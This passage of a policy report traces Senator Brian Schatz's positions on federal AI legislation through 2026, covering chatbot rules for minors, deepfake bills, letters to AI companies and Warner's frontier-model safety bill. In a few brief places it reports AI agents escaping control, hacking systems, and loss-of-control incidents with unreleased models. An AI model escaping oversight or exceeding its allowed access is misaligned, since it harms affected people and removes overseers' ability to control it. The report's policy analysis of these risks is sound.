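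Opponents still see a constitutional problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argued that parents already have tools for this and that the committee's bills would replace their judgment with "prescriptive federal mandates". It called the bills' standards vague and warned that they could restrict lawful speech. Writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) similarly called the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI.

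Mullin's objection is strongest for older teenagers. Under the bill, a 16-year-old who wants to use a chatbot to read about politics, religion or sexuality would need a parent's permission to open an account. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors and doubted that the government could require parental consent before minors hear lawful speech. Cruz has pointed out that the Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025, but that law covered pornography, and most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is ordinary speech. The consent rule for teenagers therefore looks like the part of the bill most open to a legal challenge.

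The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* contends that the bill would make companies collect more sensitive data. The April text does not require them to collect any new data about age, and it restricts what they may do with data they gather to comply. But if a regulator can punish a company for failing to recognize a child, the company still has a reason to check everyone's age. It would also have to collect some information to confirm a parent's consent.

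In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argued that Congress should prefer parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and bans. This position is closer to Schatz's bill than to Hawley's. Civil rights groups criticized the committee's bills as too weak because they would leave adults without enforceable federal rules on discrimination, transparency and the use of personal data. In response, Schatz can cite his support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

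### Why Schatz could work with Cruz

The dispute over state AI laws largely excludes children's safety. The December 2025 executive order exempts child safety protections from its effort to override state laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the Trump administration also asked Congress to leave state laws on children and chatbots alone. Cruz could therefore support a bill that let states go further without breaking with the White House, and Schatz could do so without giving up state authority.

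They had previously worked together on the Kids Off Social Media Act. That bill would set a minimum age of 13 for social media and stop companies from using algorithms to target content at users under 17, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI*, from Senator Mark Warner's office.

The CHATBOT Act suits both Cruz and Schatz. Cruz said it would "put parents back in control", which fits his preference for leaving decisions to families rather than regulators. For Schatz, it includes binding duties on AI companies, which the FTC would enforce.

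He also needed support from Cruz, the committee chair. The committee approved the CHATBOT Act just over three months after its introduction, while the GUARDRAILS Act remained there.

### Deepfakes

On deepfakes, Schatz is the lead Senate sponsor of the CONSENT Act, introduced in 2026 with a House companion by Jennifer McClellan (D-Virginia). It would let people who are sent intimate images without their consent sue the sender, and it covers AI-made forgeries, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill protects the person who receives an unwanted image. Other senators lead the bills that protect the person depicted:

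| Bill | What it does | Senate action |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (Cruz) | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice | Passed by unanimous consent; became law May 19, 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act (Durbin) | Lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them | Passed by unanimous consent January 13, 2026 |
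| NO FAKES Act (Coons) | Gives people control over AI replicas of their voice or likeness, with a takedown process | Introduced; no roll-call vote |

The first two bills passed without roll-call votes, so their passage is little evidence of Schatz's position. An earlier attempt to pass the DEFIANCE Act failed because one Republican objected, according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

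Cruz used the same power on September 30, 2026, when he alone blocked a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. The description fits the NO FAKES Act, which would also override many state laws on digital replicas, keeping only rights to sue that existed by January 2, 2025. Schatz has no known statement on that clause, though a senator who wants states to be free to act might hesitate to support it.

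Schatz's CONSENT Act relies on private lawsuits, which the April text of the CHATBOT Act leaves out. He evidently has no general objection to letting victims sue, so omitting lawsuits from the chatbot bill may have been one of the concessions he made to work with Cruz.

### Elections and scams

Other lawmakers lead the main bills on AI in elections. Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. The 2026 AI Transparency in Elections Act, a House bill by Joseph Morelle (D-New York), would require political ads to disclose substantial AI-generated content. Neither bill had advanced past introduction by August 2026, so Schatz had not cast a roll-call vote on either. No floor speech or press release by him on either bill has turned up.

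The Senate bills on AI scams in Steptoe's tracker also come from senators other than Schatz. A bill from Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito (R-West Virginia) would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and one from Curtis would raise penalties for some robocalls that use AI to imitate a person.

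## Federal safety rules for the most powerful models

Between July 2024 and September 2026, Schatz went from asking AI companies about their safety practices to backing a bill by Mark Warner (D-Virginia) that would let the government set binding standards for developers of frontier models. Cruz blocked the bill on September 29, 2026, five weeks before Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress.

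### Letters to the companies

In July 2024, Schatz led a group of senators in writing to OpenAI, shortly after former employees revealed that the company's exit agreements could stop them from criticizing it. His office described the letter as an effort to "demand answers" about safety, transparency and whistleblower protection. The senators also asked whether OpenAI would let federal agencies test its next major model before release. Within two weeks, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company was arranging early access for the government's AI Safety Institute, but this commitment was voluntary.

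Schatz wrote again on December 16, 2025, five days after Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws. This time two Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, joined him, along with Chris Coons. Their letters went to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025).

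The letters were mainly about model cards and system cards, the documents in which a company describes what a model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. In the text published by Schatz's office in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, the senators called them "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". But they said that some cards came out later than the product, that the cards followed no standard format, and that companies did not always update them after learning something new about a model already in use. They also said that developers decided for themselves which releases were major and which were minor, sometimes without explaining why.

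The senators asked the companies to commit to timely and consistent disclosures and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional and psychological wellbeing. Many of the companies had promised, at an international summit in Seoul or in support of a G7 code of conduct, to be open about how they assess national security risks, and the senators asked them to keep those promises. Answers were due by January 8, 2026.

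In the letter, the senators argued that if companies struggle with "relatively well-understood risks", such as the harm chatbots had done to children, they may also struggle with the complex risks of more powerful models. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a company could put far more work into preventing bioweapons misuse than into how its chatbot talks to teenagers. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had done so, because they depend on the same disclosures the senators found inadequate.

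The senators were asking for little compared with nutrition labels, which federal law requires on most packaged food. Their letter only requested better reports, and senators writing on their own behalf cannot compel a company to answer.

In October 2025, between the two letters, the Senate voted on an annual defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Because senators were voting on the defense bill as a whole, Schatz's vote would be weak evidence of his view on chip exports, whichever way he voted. His written questions to AMD in May 2025, about keeping its chips from those who should not have them, are better evidence.

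### What Warner's bill would require

When Congress returned from its summer recess in September 2026, AI companies had disclosed safety incidents, and a researcher resigning from Anthropic had warned that many who develop the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

Warner had proposed mandatory government access to frontier models in an earlier bill, the Secure AI Act. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would have had to give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before releasing it. An executive order had set up a voluntary version that let companies offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The Secure AI Act would not have let the government stop a release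 or make a company fix what the testers found.

Schatz cosponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would also have to implement safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents.

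If the law were already in force, a company that wanted to release a new model on March 1, 2027 would have to give the board access by January 15, 45 days earlier. The model would need to be close to its final form by then. If the company retrained it in February, the board would have examined a different version from the one the public got, so somebody would have to decide which changes restart the 45 days. The company would also need its safety plan and have to meet any standards the board had set.

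The company's duties would continue after the release. If it learned that someone had used the model to break into a retailer's customer records, it would ordinarily have 30 days to report the incident. If the model was instead breaking into the power grid's control systems, the company would probably have only 72 hours, the limit for an imminent threat to national security. It would have to choose a deadline early, perhaps before it understood what had happened. A cautious company would use the shorter one when in doubt, so the board might receive many incomplete reports.

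The bill's requirement of 45 days' access would not by itself create European-style preapproval, which Schatz told Altman in May 2025 he did not think any Democrat on the committee wanted. The enforceable standards come closer, and would differ little from preapproval if the board could hold back a model that failed to meet them. Roll Call's account does not mention that power or any specific penalties, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on both.

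The access requirement also leaves a timing gap, because the 45 days count back from release and companies can use a powerful model internally for months before they sell it. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The coalition wanted independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Incident reports could help if the reporting duty covers unreleased models, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

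### The request on the Senate floor

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, which did not yet have a number, by unanimous consent. He said it was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not spoken to a member of either party who thought the Senate could choose not to act. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to AI's effects on jobs or to who is liable for what AI agents do.

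Schatz spoke about incentives, asking whether senators trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to "voluntarily regulate themselves" instead of maximizing the value of their shares. He said his question was not about any individual chief executive or board. A company preparing to go public has a reason to release its model on schedule even if its safety staff want another month, and so do its competitors. A binding standard would make all of them wait. Andy Kim also spoke for the bill, saying it could be "part of a comprehensive approach that will help us maintain control".

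Cruz objected.

That same day, Trump and his cabinet had lunch with technology executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives. The document made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed specific steps, which it said might make sense to write into law over time. House Speaker Mike Johnson said it provided for strong internal controls and both internal and external review. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

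Schatz had asked about the executives' incentives, but Trump answered about their character. An honest executive who signs the commitment still has to answer to shareholders, and can be replaced by someone who never signed. But the commitment took effect without waiting for Congress, and companies may know better than a new federal board which tests are useful. Thom Tillis, the only supporter of the 2025 moratorium, suggested starting with rules that companies work out for themselves and perhaps a form of certification.

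The coalition had already answered this argument on September 16, when it welcomed the companies' voluntary steps toward transparency but said these steps would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Its members, who range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let the government set mandatory standards. Warner's bill would give the government that power.

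### Cruz's objections

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". An administration could use technical standards for frontier models to control which products companies may sell, favoring friendly companies or punishing critics. Democrats who distrust Trump have reason to take this risk seriously, since the board would sit in a department whose secretary he appoints.

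Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court, so judges would probably have some role under Warner's bill unless its text excluded them. Cruz's objection is also somewhat inconsistent with the rival bill he was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar. Stan had reported two weeks earlier that their draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though a company could contest the decision in federal court. Cruz was therefore considering a power at least as strong as any that Roll Call described in Warner's bill, although the negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government.

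He also complained that the bill left state laws in place. He said federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. The coalition instead wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Schatz had called in March for states to remain free to act "in the meantime". He could therefore have argued for leaving their laws alone until the new board had shown that it worked, but he did not address preemption in his reported floor remarks.

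Cruz's complaint about the process is the hardest to answer. He said Congress must not write AI laws "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner was asking a hundred senators to approve an unnumbered bill without a committee vote, a chance to amend it or a recorded vote on the floor. Congress would ordinarily give more scrutiny to a new regulator with authority over some of the country's largest companies.

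But the regular process was not moving either. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

The sponsors probably did not expect the request to succeed, since the committee's chair was negotiating a different bill, but they did force Cruz to object in public. Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana had also planned a similar request two weeks earlier, for a bill requiring a company-controlled "kill switch" in AI systems, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

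Two days after the objection, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). There has been no known vote on it since.

### The Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar talks

In early September, Gold's sources had seen the rival bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Besides granting the power to block releases, the draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cruz described the draft more narrowly, as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which might not cover an agent that breaks into computer systems on its own.

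The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not in the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and preemption by a weak federal standard, and called on the Senate floor for "independent testing and real safeguards", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

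Even an agreement might not have become law. Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The White House commitment later that month made it easier for both men to take no further action.

Schatz has not publicly taken a position on the draft. He backed Warner's bill while the talks continued, which showed that he was unwilling to rely on the talks alone. He may not have opposed them, since a senator can sponsor a stricter bill to improve the terms of a compromise.

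### Catastrophe and human control

Schatz told reporters on September 29 that if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to "deal with it". Otherwise, he said, Congress should concentrate on AI in the lame-duck session. This timeline was less urgent than asking for passage that afternoon, but Cruz's objection left him few ways to get a vote sooner.

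He went further in an interview with Civil Beat, a Honolulu news site, soon after the floor debate. Grube paraphrased Schatz as saying he does not know whether AI agents are "coming to kill us" but wants to do what he can now to make that less likely. Schatz described AI as perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and said regulation was needed to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He also said AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm. The headline quotes "Humans In Control", and according to the introduction, he wants Congress to set rules before something "horrifying" happens.

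Even a small chance of a very large disaster can justify testing and reporting rules, provided the burden of the rules is much smaller than the harm they might prevent, so a reader can accept this argument without believing that AI will probably kill everyone. Opponents have to show either that the danger is negligible or that the rules would do serious damage. Johnson argued both, saying that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its lead over China. The second point is weaker against Warner's bill. If the board found nothing wrong, the bill would delay a new model's release by at most about six weeks, even if the company waited until the model was finished to prepare for the board's review.

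In his reported remarks, Schatz did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or describe one in detail. He also treated the recent hacking incidents as evidence of the larger danger. The incidents show that companies can temporarily lose control of an agent, which makes reporting rules easier to defend, but they cannot show how likely a much worse failure is.

### The next Congress

Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority on November 3, and on December 1 they unanimously elected Schatz majority whip for the Congress that begins in January 2027. As the chamber's second-ranking Democrat, he will gauge support for bills, track votes and keep senators informed about floor business, according to Maui Now's *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip for 120th Congress, Senate’s second highest-ranking Democrat* (2026). In his statement on his election, he promised to lower costs for Hawaii's families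 and bring home federal money but did not mention AI.

AI had been an issue in the contest for party leader. John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without people in control.

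Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluations of the leading companies, and limits on recursive self-improvement, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson said the senator had been working for months on a comprehensive AI agenda for January.

*Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Schatz voted for Schumer, who won 38 to 12. The vote is poor evidence of what Schatz thinks of Van Hollen's AI plan, because senators had many other reasons to choose between Schumer and Van Hollen. No statement by Schatz about a select committee has turned up.

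Schatz has also not publicly supported or rejected a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In early September, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was planning a bill to do both. The legislation he unveiled on September 23 would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Warner's bill is based on the assumption that companies will keep releasing stronger models, and it aims to make those releases safer. Schatz could support it as a first step toward a ban or as a way to make a ban unnecessary.

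The new majority will take control of the Commerce Committee's agenda from Cruz, but he could still block requests for unanimous consent. Under current rules, an AI safety bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Josh Hawley is a possible supporter, since he called for mandatory pre-release testing in a Washington Post op-ed on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

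As whip, Schatz will have to find those votes for whichever bill the party chooses. That bill may not be the one he cosponsored, and it may include some preemption.
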